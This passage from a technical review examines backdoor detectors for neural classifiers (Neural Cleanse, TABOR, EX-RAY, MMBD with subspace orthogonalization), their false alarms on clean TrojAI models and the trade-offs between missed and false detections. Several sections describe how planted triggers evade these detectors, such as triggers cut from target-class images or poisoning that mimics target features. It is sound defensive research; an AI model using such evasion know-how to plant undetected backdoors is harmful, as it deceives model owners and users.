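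A better experiment would train clean models that differ only in whether they received adversarial training, and run the same detectors on all of them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small test of this kind that instead varied the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. It used language models and a detector that examines how training changed the weights. The detector wrongly reported two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold. After the researchers rescaled every model's weight changes to a common size, the detector reported none of the six and still found every backdoored model in that run. The false alarms therefore came from an ordinary difference in training and involved no patch.

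### Why one source gives 40% and another 3%

*EX-RAY* states that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in Round 2 have natural backdoors that are hard to distinguish from injected ones. For the same round, Reese and colleagues list 2 candidates among 72 clean models, or about 3%, but this figure measures something different.

| | Up to 40% | 2 of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Public training set | Hidden test set |
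| Detector | Probably ABS alone, with a limit of 900 pixels | The best submission from each qualifying team |
| What counts | ABS reports the model | At least half of the submissions misjudge it |

The 40% probably comes from the 218 clean models that ABS reported at 900 pixels. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the gap. If the test set resembled the training set, ABS alone would have reported about 29 of the test set's 72 clean models, and a count as low as 2 would be very unlikely by chance.

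The choice of detector matters more. To qualify, a team's best submission needed an average cross entropy below a limit, which Reese and colleagues set at 0.65 in a related analysis. A detector that gives every model a score of 0.5 gets 0.693. ABS alone got 0.685 on the Round 2 test set, so it would not have qualified. Adding EX-RAY's filter for natural features lowered this to 0.324, the best score Reese and colleagues list for the round, so their count very likely includes ABS with the filter. On the training set, the filter cut the number of clean models reported at 900 pixels from 218 to 19, or 3.4% of the clean models.

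Requiring half of the teams to be wrong lowers the figure further. Suppose five detectors each wrongly report 15% of the clean models, and their errors are independent. At least three will be wrong about the same model only 2.7% of the time, or about 2 models in 72. Each detector raises about 11 false alarms in this example, but the count excludes nearly all of them.

Neither figure measures the share of clean models with a natural backdoor. The 40% depends on the size limit and would have been over 72% at 3,200 pixels. It may also count models whose patterns work only on the images used in the search. The 3% leaves out every clean model with a strong patch that the teams' detectors either missed or correctly dismissed.

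### How often Neural Cleanse reports clean models

The earlier counts for Neural Cleanse ranged from none of 5 clean models to 6 of 10. *EX-RAY*, from a team that did not develop the detector, gives a count over many more models. Neural Cleanse reported 332 of the 552 clean models in Round 2, or 60%. It also reported 180 models with polygon triggers. The paper puts the total number of these models at 252 in one place and 276 in another, so the detection rate was either 71% or 65%, only slightly higher than the rate for clean models.

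The number of classes cannot easily explain so many false alarms. If mask norms in clean models followed a normal distribution, the usual threshold of 2 would flag about 11% of models with 5 classes and 44% of those with 25 classes, the most in any Round 2 model. A poor estimate of the spread could add more false alarms, but the similar signs probably contributed too. Neural Cleanse was also poorly suited to this round's triggers, many of which affected only one source class.

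Some of the false positives may come from the decision rule rather than the search. The same experiment included a detector from SRI, one of the TrojAI teams, which searches for triggers and passes the results to a trained classifier. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a simple rule that looked for the best separation, the detector wrongly reported 272 of 552 clean models, or 49%. With the classifier, it wrongly reported 17 of 158, or 11%, and still found 120 of 146 poisoned models. The two tests used different sets of models, so the comparison is not exact. The classifier also needed 800 labelled models from the same round for training, and someone who has downloaded a single model has nothing comparable.

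Recent false-positive rates for Neural Cleanse are hard to find. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested it on versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The patterns Neural Cleanse found had a success rate of 99.6% on the clean models and between 99.3% and 99.5% on models with four kinds of backdoor, so success alone is no evidence of a backdoor, even in this much newer type of model. The masks did differ in size, averaging about 9,900 for the clean models and between 570 and 4,900 for the backdoored ones. The success rates don't show how many clean models Neural Cleanse would report.

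Newer detectors also raise false alarms. The one in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) wrongly reported 12 of 48 clean models. It reports a class only if that class appears in both of two independently produced groups of suspects, and a chance match becomes less likely as the number of classes grows. Accordingly, the paper finds the detector most reliable on clean models with many classes. Neural Cleanse should instead raise more false alarms as the number of classes grows, because each additional class gives it another chance to find an outlier.

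## Judging a recovered pattern by its size, shape and position

Neural Cleanse judges each pattern only by the size of its mask. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made the first full attempt to filter out the resulting false alarms by also considering a pattern's shape, its position and how the classifier reacts to it. Like Neural Cleanse, the TABOR detector searches for one pattern per class and looks for an outlier, but its search favours different patterns and its outlier test uses a different measure.

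TABOR is meant to find only planted backdoors. Guo and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring natural ones, both from the US Army Research Office's announcement of TrojAI: defensive training removes many natural backdoors but not planted ones, and natural triggers are less robust and have low success rates in the real world. They also consider only triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the image. A trigger in the middle might hide something a person needs to see, such as the number on a speed limit sign.

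### Three observations about false patterns

Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one poisoned traffic-sign classifier, searched both for patterns, and compared the results with the planted trigger. They counted a pattern as false if it came from the clean model, if it led to a class that nobody had attacked, or if it led to the right class but hardly overlapped with the planted trigger. They made three observations:

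1. Many false patterns are either scattered across the image or very large.
2. Some false patterns are compact and of a reasonable size, but cover the key object in the picture.
3. When the search does find the planted trigger, the pattern it returns covers the trigger but is larger.

Two classifiers are a small sample for drawing general rules. The search, as Guo and colleagues describe it, also did not penalize size, unlike the search in Neural Cleanse, so some very large patterns were to be expected.

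### Four penalties

TABOR adds four penalties to the usual loss ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)). The first removes patterns that are too large:

R₁ = λ₁ · E(m) + λ₂ · E(Δ′), where Δ′ = (1 − m) * Δ

As before, m is the mask and Δ is the pattern's colours. Δ′ is any colour the search left outside the mask, and E is the elastic net, the sum of the L1 and L2 norms.

The second penalty removes scattered patterns:

R₂ = λ₃ · s(m) + λ₄ · s(Δ′)

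s(m) = Σ (m[i, j] − m[i, j+1])² + Σ (m[i, j] − m[i+1, j])²

The function s adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A solid square of 4 by 4 pixels in the middle of an image gives s = 16, because 16 pairs of neighbours lie across its border. If the same 16 pixels are spread out so that none of them touch, s rises to 64. The square gives only 8 in a corner, where two of its sides have no neighbours, so this penalty also slightly favours corners.

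The third penalty removes patterns that cover the key object:

R₃ = λ₅ · ℓ(y, f(x * (1 − m)))

Here y is the true class, and the classifier receives the image with the masked area blanked out. If the classifier can no longer recognise the sign, the mask was covering something important, and the penalty is large.

The fourth penalty removes pixels that a recovered trigger does not need:

R₄ = λ₆ · ℓ(yₜ, f(m * Δ))

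The fourth penalty requires the classifier to choose the target class even when the pattern is shown alone on an empty background. Guo and colleagues took the idea from methods that explain a classification by searching for the smallest part of an image that produces the same result. In an image with a trigger, that part should be the trigger. The fourth penalty doesn't limit the pattern's size, so the size penalty is still needed to remove extra pixels. It also doesn't remove natural features of the target class, because a picture of a toaster shown alone is also classified as "toaster".

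The six weights λ₁ to λ₆ start small. TABOR regularly tests the current pattern on clean images. If the pattern changes enough of the answers, TABOR multiplies the weights by a fixed factor; otherwise, it divides them by the same factor. It stops when the penalties no longer change much.

### The quality score

Even with these penalties, the search returns a pattern for every class. TABOR therefore gives each pattern a score, and a low score means that the pattern looks like a planted trigger:

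A = log(|F| / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

F is a map that is 1 where the pattern has colour and 0 elsewhere, |F| is the number of pixels set to 1, and d is the image width. The first two terms measure area and scatter. The other three use success rates on clean images: a₁ is the pattern's attack success rate, a₂ is the classifier's accuracy after TABOR cuts the pattern out of the images, and a₃ is its accuracy in assigning the pattern alone to the target class.

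Using natural logarithms, a solid 4-by-4 square in the corner of a 32-by-32-pixel image scores about −9.0 if all three rates are 100%. A pattern of 100 scattered pixels scores about −1.2 if the rates are 90%, 50% and 30%. TABOR then applies Neural Cleanse's outlier test to the scores of all the classes.

Because the score adds logarithms, a small area can make up for a low success rate. Other things being equal, a pattern that works on 40% of images gets the same score as one twice as large that works on 80%. The outlier test still compares each class with the model's other classes, as in Neural Cleanse.

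### Results on traffic signs and ImageNet

Guo and colleagues tested both detectors on classifiers for 43 kinds of German traffic sign (32 by 32 pixel images) and for 50 ImageNet classes (224 by 224). For each dataset they trained one clean model and 20 poisoned ones. Half of the triggers were plain squares in the top left or bottom right corner, and half were Firefox logos in the top right or bottom left. The triggers were 6 to 14 pixels wide on the traffic signs and 20 to 100 pixels wide on ImageNet, so the largest covered about a fifth of the image. The table gives the results from *TABOR*.

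| | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, clean model | Wrongly reported | Passed |
| TABOR, clean model | Passed | Passed |
| Neural Cleanse, 20 poisoned models | 5 found, 1 reported for the wrong class, 14 missed | 2 found, 18 missed |
| TABOR, 20 poisoned models | 20 found | 20 found |

A backdoor counts as found even if the detector also reports classes that nobody attacked. Guo and colleagues write that TABOR typically reported such classes. Like the developers of Neural Cleanse, they consider the extra reports harmless.

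TABOR clearly finds more backdoors of this kind, but the evidence about its false alarms comes from only two clean models. It flagged neither, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 78%.

The published version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), covers five datasets, again with one clean model and 20 poisoned models each. It also changes the method considerably. The penalties for scattered patterns and for covering the key object are gone, and a pruning step replaces the fourth penalty. After the search, TABOR looks for a smaller mask m̂ that still produces the target class, and computes

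A = log((|m| − |m̂|) / d²) − log(a₁)

Guo and colleagues expect pruning to remove more from a false pattern than from a planted trigger, and they expect false patterns to work on fewer images. The new score therefore does not rely directly on assumptions about a trigger's position or shape.

The new TABOR passed all five clean models, while Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged two, one for traffic signs and one for ImageNet. Neural Cleanse had passed the clean ImageNet model in the 2019 test. Retraining or the random starting point of the search may explain the difference. When Guo and colleagues applied their new score to the patterns Neural Cleanse had found, all five clean models passed, so a better decision rule alone was enough to remove both false alarms in this test.

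Five clean models are still very few, and TABOR's results on poisoned models give some reason for caution. It reported at least one extra class in 5 of the 20 poisoned traffic-sign models, 4 of the 20 ImageNet models, and 2 of the 20 models for one of the face datasets. If it made these mistakes at the same rates on clean models, it would still have a 54% chance of clearing all five.

### Where the premises fail

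The 2019 version of TABOR relies on three premises: a planted trigger is in a corner, has a simple shape, and is more compact than a natural pattern. TABOR may miss a planted trigger that breaks one of them. A natural patch that meets all three can cause a false alarm.

The assumption that a trigger sits in a corner fails for sunglasses on a face or a sticker on a stop sign. The third penalty may be small for a small sticker, since the stop sign is still easy to recognise with that part blanked out, but probably not for sunglasses, which cover much of what identifies a face. Natural patches can also work in a corner. In TrojAI's Round 11, the evaluators' large patches in the top right corner of the background consistently succeeded against clean models.

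Guo and colleagues justify the premise about shape by saying that attackers usually choose simple triggers to make sure the attack works. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, planted triggers that were not simple, including scattered bullet holes, which worked on 91% of test images, and a bug together with a butterfly, which worked on 98%. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that methods that limit a trigger's size assume a fixed pattern, and so fail to detect triggers that have no shape, such as a change of image style.

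The premise about compactness fails for clean models like the one in which Tao and colleagues found a very small but effective patch. If such a patch leaves the main object visible, none of TABOR's penalties is a strong reason to reject it. But the third penalty should help with the two octagonal signs in TrojAI's Round 2. If TABOR blanks out the symbol, the classifier can no longer tell the two signs apart, so the penalty for a pattern over the symbol is high.

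A search may still find a compact pattern when the planted trigger is large, because a classifier often responds to part of the trigger. Xiang and colleagues cropped one of their triggers, a picture of a bug, to 36% of its size, and it still worked on 73% of images. For other triggers the rate fell to between 21% and 69%. TABOR found compact patterns for the largest triggers on ImageNet.

### Fixing the area and measuring the success rate

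Neural Cleanse and TABOR ask how small a pattern can be and still work. Xiang and colleagues instead fix the area and measure how many images the best pattern of that size can redirect. They call the result the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. Like the class-pair detector that three of them had developed earlier, the method treats every pair of source and target classes separately. It has four steps:

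1. Choose a small square in a fixed place, such as the top left corner.
2. Optimise the colours inside the square to raise the probability of the target class on clean images of the source class, and record the share of images that change to that class.
3. Repeat this with squares of several widths, from 8% to 22% of the image's width, and average the shares.
4. Take the highest average over all pairs, and report a backdoor if it exceeds a threshold.

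In symbols, for source class s, target class t and a square of width w,

ρ(s, t, w) = (number of images changed from s to t) / (number of images tested)

For an image 32 pixels wide, w runs from 3 to 7. The second step is an ordinary patch attack with a fixed mask, which is easier to optimise because the program does not also have to find the mask. The threshold is the same for every model, so the verdict does not depend on how similar a model's other classes are to each other.

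The square can be in any position because Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker varies the trigger's position in the training images to make it look natural. A bird used as a trigger, for example, has to be in the sky. The classifier then learns to respond to the trigger wherever it appears.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on nine poisoned models and a clean counterpart of each, covering five datasets and five network designs. Every backdoor had a single source class. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated all the poisoned models from all the clean ones, and the highest-scoring class pair was always the one the attacker had chosen. Neural Cleanse found only two of the nine backdoors, even though the researchers tuned its settings for each model.

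The method flagged none of the nine clean models, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 28%. Xiang and colleagues also determined the range of good thresholds from the same models they tested it on, so the method might do worse on new ones.

Xiang and colleagues identify two conditions that can cause false alarms, one of which is a shortage of clean images. With more than 10 images per class, a clean model differed clearly from its poisoned version, but with fewer, the clean model's success rate quickly approached 100% as the square grew. They recommend a lower threshold in this situation, but that would produce more false alarms, and their own explanation implies that the threshold should be higher.

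The other condition is a square that is too large. If it is as big as the real objects in the pictures, the search can draw an object of the target class. The results from TrojAI's Round 11 suggest that this could be a serious problem. Those images are 256 pixels wide, so the limits of 8% and 22% correspond to squares of 21 to 56 pixels. The evaluators' background patches of 32 and 48 pixels fall within this range, and both sizes usually worked well on clean models, so the method would probably have reported many clean models as backdoored. Xiang and colleagues suggest adapting the upper limit to each dataset, for example by choosing the size at which half of the class pairs reach a success rate of 40%.

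The method may also miss triggers that the attacker always puts in the same place. Xiang and colleagues planted a butterfly in the bottom left corner of every poisoned image. The butterfly worked on 99.7% of test images when they put it in exactly that position, 47.8% when they moved it up one pixel, 14.4% when they moved it right one pixel, and 4.1% when they placed it randomly. A search in the top left corner would have little chance of finding it.

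Xiang and colleagues see such a trigger as a weak attack, which is reasonable for physical objects. But an attacker who edits image files can place a trigger exactly, and TABOR's tests used such triggers. TABOR would be the better choice against a fixed logo in a corner, and the fixed-area method against an object that can appear anywhere, but a model's owner does not know in advance which kind to expect.

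### Effective patterns that nobody planted in a poisoned model

A pattern that looks nothing like the planted trigger can still be a result of the backdoor, as one patch in TrojAI's Round 11 illustrated. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2021), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter made new triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the original trigger or having any of the training data.

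One method first makes the classifier more robust by putting a noise-removing network in front of it and combining its answers for many noisy copies of each image. It then alters a test image strongly until the robust version gets it wrong. If the classifier is poisoned, the altered image often contains conspicuous patches of colour. A person cuts out one of these patches, or makes a new one with the same colours, and uses it as a trigger on other images.

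Sun and colleagues tried this on six ImageNet classifiers, poisoned using three methods. In every case, the best new trigger worked on more images than the original one. The smallest difference was 93.8% compared with 90.0%, and the largest was 89.2% compared with 72.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the new triggers, because each was the best of several attempts, and because the original triggers worked on only 59% to 94% of images, which left more room for improvement than a trigger that works nearly every time would.

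In another test, the planted trigger was a black-and-white pattern, and the classifier distinguished pandas from airplanes. The planted trigger worked on 75.8% of images, while two noisy patches that looked completely different from it worked on 88.6% and 83.0%.

Such patches could be adversarial patches that work on any classifier. To check this, Sun and colleagues made patches for a clean classifier in the same way. The classifier made mistakes on only 8.0% of images with one of these patches and 1.8% with another. The backdoor therefore probably made the poisoned classifiers easier to attack by this method. The comparison does not show that clean classifiers lack strong patches, because they took each patch from a single altered image and did not optimise it to work on many.

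Guo and colleagues tested TABOR on an ImageNet model whose planted trigger was a Firefox logo 20 pixels wide. The recovered pattern covered only about 1% of the logo, and about 95% of the pattern lay outside it. They counted the backdoor as found because the target class was right, although their definition of a false pattern includes one that hardly overlaps with the trigger. The pattern may have been an alternative trigger created by the backdoor, or a natural patch for the same class. An owner who dismissed it because it did not look like a deliberate symbol would have kept a poisoned model.

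## Comparing a recovered pattern with the features of the target class

*EX-RAY* examines the features inside the network through which a pattern works, rather than the pattern's size, shape or position. A patch that turns hummingbirds into juncos in a clean model should work through features that already distinguish the two birds, such as the beak. A planted yellow square is unrelated to its target class, so it should work through other features. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) also attributes false alarms from Neural Cleanse and ABS to natural features, which it describes as inevitable.

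EX-RAY takes each pattern that another detector has found, together with the source and target class, and tests whether the pattern is natural. If all of a model's patterns are natural, the model counts as clean. EX-RAY can therefore clear a model that the first detector flagged, but it cannot find a backdoor that the first detector missed.

### Exchanging features between two classes

EX-RAY works at one layer, usually the second-to-last convolutional layer. Let g(x) be that layer's output for image x. It consists of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image a learned feature appears. Let h be the rest of the network, so the model's answer is h(g(x)). For a source image x_v of class V and a target image x_t of class T, EX-RAY looks for a mask M that satisfies two conditions:

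h((1 − M) * g(x_v) + M * g(x_t)) = T

h((1 − M) * g(x_t) + M * g(x_v)) = V

The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each feature map. A value of 1 exchanges the map completely, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.5 mixes the two versions equally. After the exchange, the model must give the source image the target's label and the target image the source's label.

Exchanging every map always works, so EX-RAY looks for the mask with the smallest total. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the method, explains why using two faces as an example. If exchanging the noses is enough to exchange the names, exchanging the noses and mouths also works, but the mouths do not distinguish the two people.

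The program starts with a mask of ones and minimises

ΣM + w₁ · CE₁ + w₂ · CE₂

CE₁ and CE₂ are the cross-entropy losses for the two conditions. Each weight w is large while its loss is above a set limit and small once the loss falls below it. The program therefore works mainly on meeting the conditions first, then on shrinking the mask.

A mask for two classes should work for more than one pair of images. Ten images from each class make 100 possible pairs, so EX-RAY uses ten random pairs that include every image once.

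The exchange must work in both directions because a pattern can change the model's prediction by suppressing features of the source class, without adding any of the target's. A search for features to copy into source images could miss this. In one clean model from TrojAI's Round 3, the one-directional masks for the two classes and for the natural pattern shared only one feature map, while the two-directional masks shared many.

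### Comparing the two masks

EX-RAY computes two masks. M₁ separates ordinary source images from ordinary target images. M₂ separates source images from the same images with the pattern on them. The pattern counts as natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

The left side measures how much the masks overlap. With the default β of 0.8, the overlap must exceed 80% of the smaller mask.

The masks of a natural pattern may still differ, because the search is partly random and uses few images. EX-RAY therefore also swaps the masks, using M₂ to exchange features between source and target images and M₁ to exchange them between source images with and without the pattern. If more than 80% of the predictions change as intended in every case, EX-RAY also counts the pattern as natural.

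An invented example shows how the first rule works. Suppose a clean classifier chooses between "hummingbird" and "junco" by computing

3 · beak + 2 · eye

and answers "junco" if the result is at least 4. A junco picture has a value of 1 for both features and scores 5, while a hummingbird picture has 0 for both and scores 0. Two further features, wing and leaves, have no effect. The smallest exchange that raises the hummingbird to 4 takes all of the beak and half of the eye. It also lowers the junco to 1, so both answers change.

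In a poisoned version of the classifier, the score also includes 5 · purple. Ordinary birds have no purple, so M₁ stays the same. The table compares M₁ with the masks for three patterns.

| Comparison | Beak | Eye | Purple | Overlap / smaller total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird and junco (M₁) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| Patch like a junco's head (beak 1.25, eye 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 / 1.25 = 1 | Natural |
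| Purple square (purple 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 | Planted |
| Purple beak (beak 1.2, purple 0.4) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 / 1.2 = 0.83 | Natural |

EX-RAY wrongly dismisses the purple beak because most of the pattern's effect comes from the beak, a feature that separates the two birds. The beak contributes only 3.6, so the pattern needs the backdoor to reach 4 and would fail on a clean model.

### Why simpler comparisons fail

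A simpler test would measure how close source images with the pattern are to ordinary target images inside the network. A natural pattern should bring them closer than a planted trigger does. *EX-RAY* reports a distance of 0.59 for poisoned model #7 and 0.74 for clean model #123, both from Round 2. The clean model's distance is larger, the opposite of what the test requires, even though its two octagonal signs differ only in a small symbol. The distance includes every feature map, even those that don't affect the choice between the two classes.

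DeepLift is an attribution method, which means it estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer. The researchers used it to select the most important 10% of neurons for each set of images, and compared only the neurons in both selections. The distances were then 0.22 for the poisoned model and 0.21 for the clean one, too close to separate the models. Neurons that respond to blue or to eight sides may be important for recognising both octagons, but they can't be used to distinguish them.

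Besides the two illustrative models, the researchers tested these methods on all 552 clean models in the public part of Round 2 and the 276 with polygon triggers. Each method had to filter the patterns that ABS found.

| Filter | Backdoored models still reported, of 276 | Clean models still reported, of 552 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 218 |
| Distance between all activations | 188 | 93 |
| DeepLift | 152 | 11 |
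| Occlusion, another attribution method | 173 | 24 |
| EX-RAY, source to target only | 157 | 19 |
| EX-RAY, both directions | 198 | 19 |

Attribution removes false alarms about as well as EX-RAY does, but it also dismisses more planted triggers. Using both directions helps by a similar amount in this round, detecting 41 more backdoors with the same number of false alarms. In Round 4, where detectors had fewer clean images, using both directions also reduced false alarms for polygon triggers from 82 to 53.

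### How many false alarms EX-RAY removes

ABS searches for polygon triggers and filter triggers separately. For a filter trigger, it reconstructs a colour transformation instead of a patch. The table shows the results of both searches before and after EX-RAY.

| Models and trigger | Backdoored models found | Clean models reported |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
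| Round 2, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

*EX-RAY* summarises these results as 78–100% fewer false positives with a small increase of 0–30% in false negatives. The second range is the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY dismissed. It was 0% for seven ImageNet models and between 15% and 30% in the six TrojAI tests. For polygons in Round 2, missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78, an increase that does not seem small.

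Missing a few more backdoors in return for far fewer false alarms can still be worthwhile when backdoors are rare. In the earlier example with 10 poisoned models among 1,000, adding EX-RAY would cut ABS's false alarms from about 390 to about 34, but it would also reduce the number of backdoors found from about 9 to about 7. An owner could investigate the remaining 41 flagged models much more easily than 400, although about five out of six alarms would still be false.

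The reported accuracy gains of 17 to 41 percentage points can be misleading because the tests contained more clean models than poisoned ones. For polygons in Round 4, accuracy rose from 44% to 86%, but labeling every model clean would have scored 78%.

TrojAI's hidden test sets provide a better check because they had equal numbers of clean and poisoned models and the researchers did not know which were which. After the researchers tuned the combined detector on the public models, EX-RAY raised the AUC of ABS on the hidden sets from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in Round 3, and from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.90 in Round 4.

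With EX-RAY, a high size limit also produces fewer false positives. When the researchers raised the limit for Round 2 from 900 to 1,600 pixels, the combination found 12 more backdoors and wrongly flagged 27 more clean models as backdoored. The choice of layer has a larger effect. At a layer in the middle of the network, the combination found 215 backdoors and wrongly flagged 54 clean models, while at the last convolutional layer it found 141 and wrongly flagged 6.

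EX-RAY's benefit varied across other detectors. It cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms in Round 2 from 332 to 73, but correct detections also fell, from 180 to 127. The text gives accuracies of 44.7% before and 70.8% after, while the table gives 48.3% and 73.2%. Only the table's figures fit the counts. They imply that there were 276 backdoored models, of which the combination found 46%. SRI's detector used a trained classifier that had already removed most of the natural patterns. Adding EX-RAY reduced its false alarms from 17 to 9 of 158 and lost one correct detection.

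*BEAGLE* (2023), a later add-on for five trigger-inversion detectors, involves a similar trade-off. It greatly reduces false positives but slightly increases false negatives, and it improves accuracy by 10–15%.

If natural patterns rely on features that separate the classes, they should also be harder to remove without harming the model. *EX-RAY* reports a test of this on five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers. The researchers retrained each model to ignore its smallest pattern and then searched again. For the poisoned models, the average pattern size rose from 19 to 97 and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. For the clean models, the size rose only from 26 to 60 and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. These results support the premise, although the test covered only ten models.

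### Triggers as large as ordinary objects

The composite, reflection and hidden-trigger attacks use large triggers. To find them, ABS needed size limits so high that it also reported 53 of 57 clean models as backdoored. With EX-RAY, it reported only 10 clean models and still found 15 of the 16 backdoors. But nobody would choose those limits for ABS alone, so this comparison exaggerates the improvement.

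In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues gave ABS the best size limit for each test. They also focused more on detecting complex backdoors and less on removing false alarms, and expanded the evaluation to 4,246 models. The main TrojAI results stayed the same. For composite attacks, they tested 100 clean and 100 backdoored models across five datasets. ABS alone detected 71 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 45 clean ones, while ABS with EX-RAY detected 92 and wrongly flagged 21.

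Both kinds of error fell because detection no longer relied on the pattern's size to separate the two groups. ABS could search for patterns covering up to half of the image, and EX-RAY could then filter out the natural ones. A false-positive rate of 21% is still high, though, and the rate for reflection attacks was between 15% and 20%.

One of these tests used a face recogniser with a backdoor that depends on the combined features of two people. The patterns ABS recovered from this model and from a clean one both looked like noise. Inside the network, the clean model's pattern used features that distinguish the source person from the target person, while the poisoned model's pattern mostly used other features. A pattern can therefore be natural even if it looks like noise.

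### Planted triggers made from natural features

EX-RAY should be least reliable when the planted trigger contains features of the target class, which can happen by accident. In one poisoned TrojAI model, the source and target signs had different border colours, one red and one white, and the trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the recovered pattern as natural.

An attacker could also deliberately make a trigger from features of the target class. Liu and colleagues cut four triggers of different sizes from a dog picture and used each one to poison ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, with "dog" as the target class. They also measured how well the triggers worked on clean models.

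| Trigger size in pixels, of 1,024 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on clean models | 39% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| Poisoned models found | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Clean models reported | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The smallest trigger closely resembles the hard case discussed earlier, in which an attacker takes a pattern that already works on 40% of images and makes it reliable. EX-RAY identified all ten of these backdoors, so using a piece of the target class is not enough to hide a trigger. Retraining may have given the model more ways to recognise that exact piece.

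For the largest trigger, EX-RAY missed half of the backdoors. Liu and colleagues argue that this is hardly a meaningful attack, because the trigger covers a fifth of the image and already works on 70% of images in clean models. That is reasonable as a point about additional harm, but the owner would still have a poisoned model from a dishonest supplier, and EX-RAY would classify it as clean.

Another attack trains the poisoned model so that images with the trigger produce internal features similar to those of ordinary target images. *EX-RAY* found the backdoor at every usable strength, but the share of 20 clean models it wrongly reported as backdoored rose from 0% to 65%. The attack did not change those clean models, so the researchers presumably had to loosen the decision rule to keep detecting the poisoned one. The strongest attack reduced the model's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 82%,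 which might make a buyer suspicious. A weaker version lowered accuracy by only one percentage point and still came with a false-positive rate of 20%.

Liu and colleagues also made triggers whose pixels resemble a third class but whose features inside the network resemble the target class. EX-RAY detected 75% of these backdoors and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models as backdoored.

### Natural patches that use other features

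A natural patch does not have to work through features that separate the two classes. One clean TrojAI model had two classes of sign that looked alike, even in their symbols, and ABS found a small pattern that made the model classify one as the other without resembling either. *EX-RAY* explains that arbitrary small changes may be enough when two classes are this similar. Because the pattern had little in common with the features separating the signs, the EX-RAY method classed it as planted, and the false alarm remained.

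An optimised patch may exaggerate the features of its target class, as Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker might, or it may exploit a quirk of the model that plays no part in recognising ordinary images. EX-RAY can dismiss the first kind but not the second. Its results suggest that most of the patterns ABS found in clean models used class features, or that the extra test with exchanged masks identified them anyway. EX-RAY still reported 19 clean models as backdoored in Round 2. Some of the patterns found in those models could be of the second kind, but nobody has classified them.

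### Detection by maximum margin

EX-RAY checks a pattern only after the search has finished. A search of a poisoned model may return a natural pattern, as Neural Cleanse sometimes did when it returned an airplane's wing instead of the planted rectangle. EX-RAY would then correctly classify the pattern as natural, and the backdoor would go unreported. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) avoids this by steering the search away from natural features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) applies CSO to several detectors.

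They first developed it for maximum-margin detection, or MMBD, which does not look for a patch at all. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For each class t, MMBD searches for any image z, however meaningless, that maximises the margin

s_t(z) − max over k ≠ t of s_k(z)

where s_k(z) is the logit of class k. It then reports a backdoor if one class can reach an unusually large margin compared with the others. The method relies on the observation that a poisoned model tends to overfit to the trigger, which should increase the margin its target class can reach. MMBD needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger's form.

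An adversarial patch cannot directly cause a false alarm in MMBD, because it searches over whole images. But even without a backdoor, a class can reach a large margin if its features are strong or unlike those of any other class. MMBD may then flag a clean model as backdoored. In a poisoned model, such a class may hide the backdoor, since the target class no longer stands out.

### Suppressing a class's own features

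Yang and colleagues explain their remedy with a linear classifier, in which the logit of class k is the product of a weight vector w_k and the input vector y. They assume that the weight vector of an unattacked class is a combination of its training images. The target class's weight vector also includes a contribution from images with the trigger.

If the input has length 1 and can point in any direction, the largest possible logit for class k is the length of its weight vector w_k. Suppose an unattacked class has the weights (5, 0, 0) and the target class has (0, 3, 2), where the 2 comes from the trigger. The largest logits are then 5 and √13, or about 3.6, so the unattacked class looks more suspicious. If the input must also be at right angles to all training images of the class under test, the search can no longer use the 5 or the 3. The largest logit then falls to 0 for the unattacked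 class and 2 for the target class.

This argument does not hold exactly for real models. If a class has enough varied training images, they cover every direction, and no input can meet the strict requirement. Yang and colleagues therefore replace that requirement with a penalty inside the network, based on a few clean images.

For each class t, they learn a mask v over the output of the last convolutional layer. With g now standing for the network up to that layer, h for the rest, and ℓ for the cross-entropy loss, they minimise the sum over clean images x of class t of

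ℓ(t, h(v * g(x))) − ℓ(t, h((1 − v) * g(x)))

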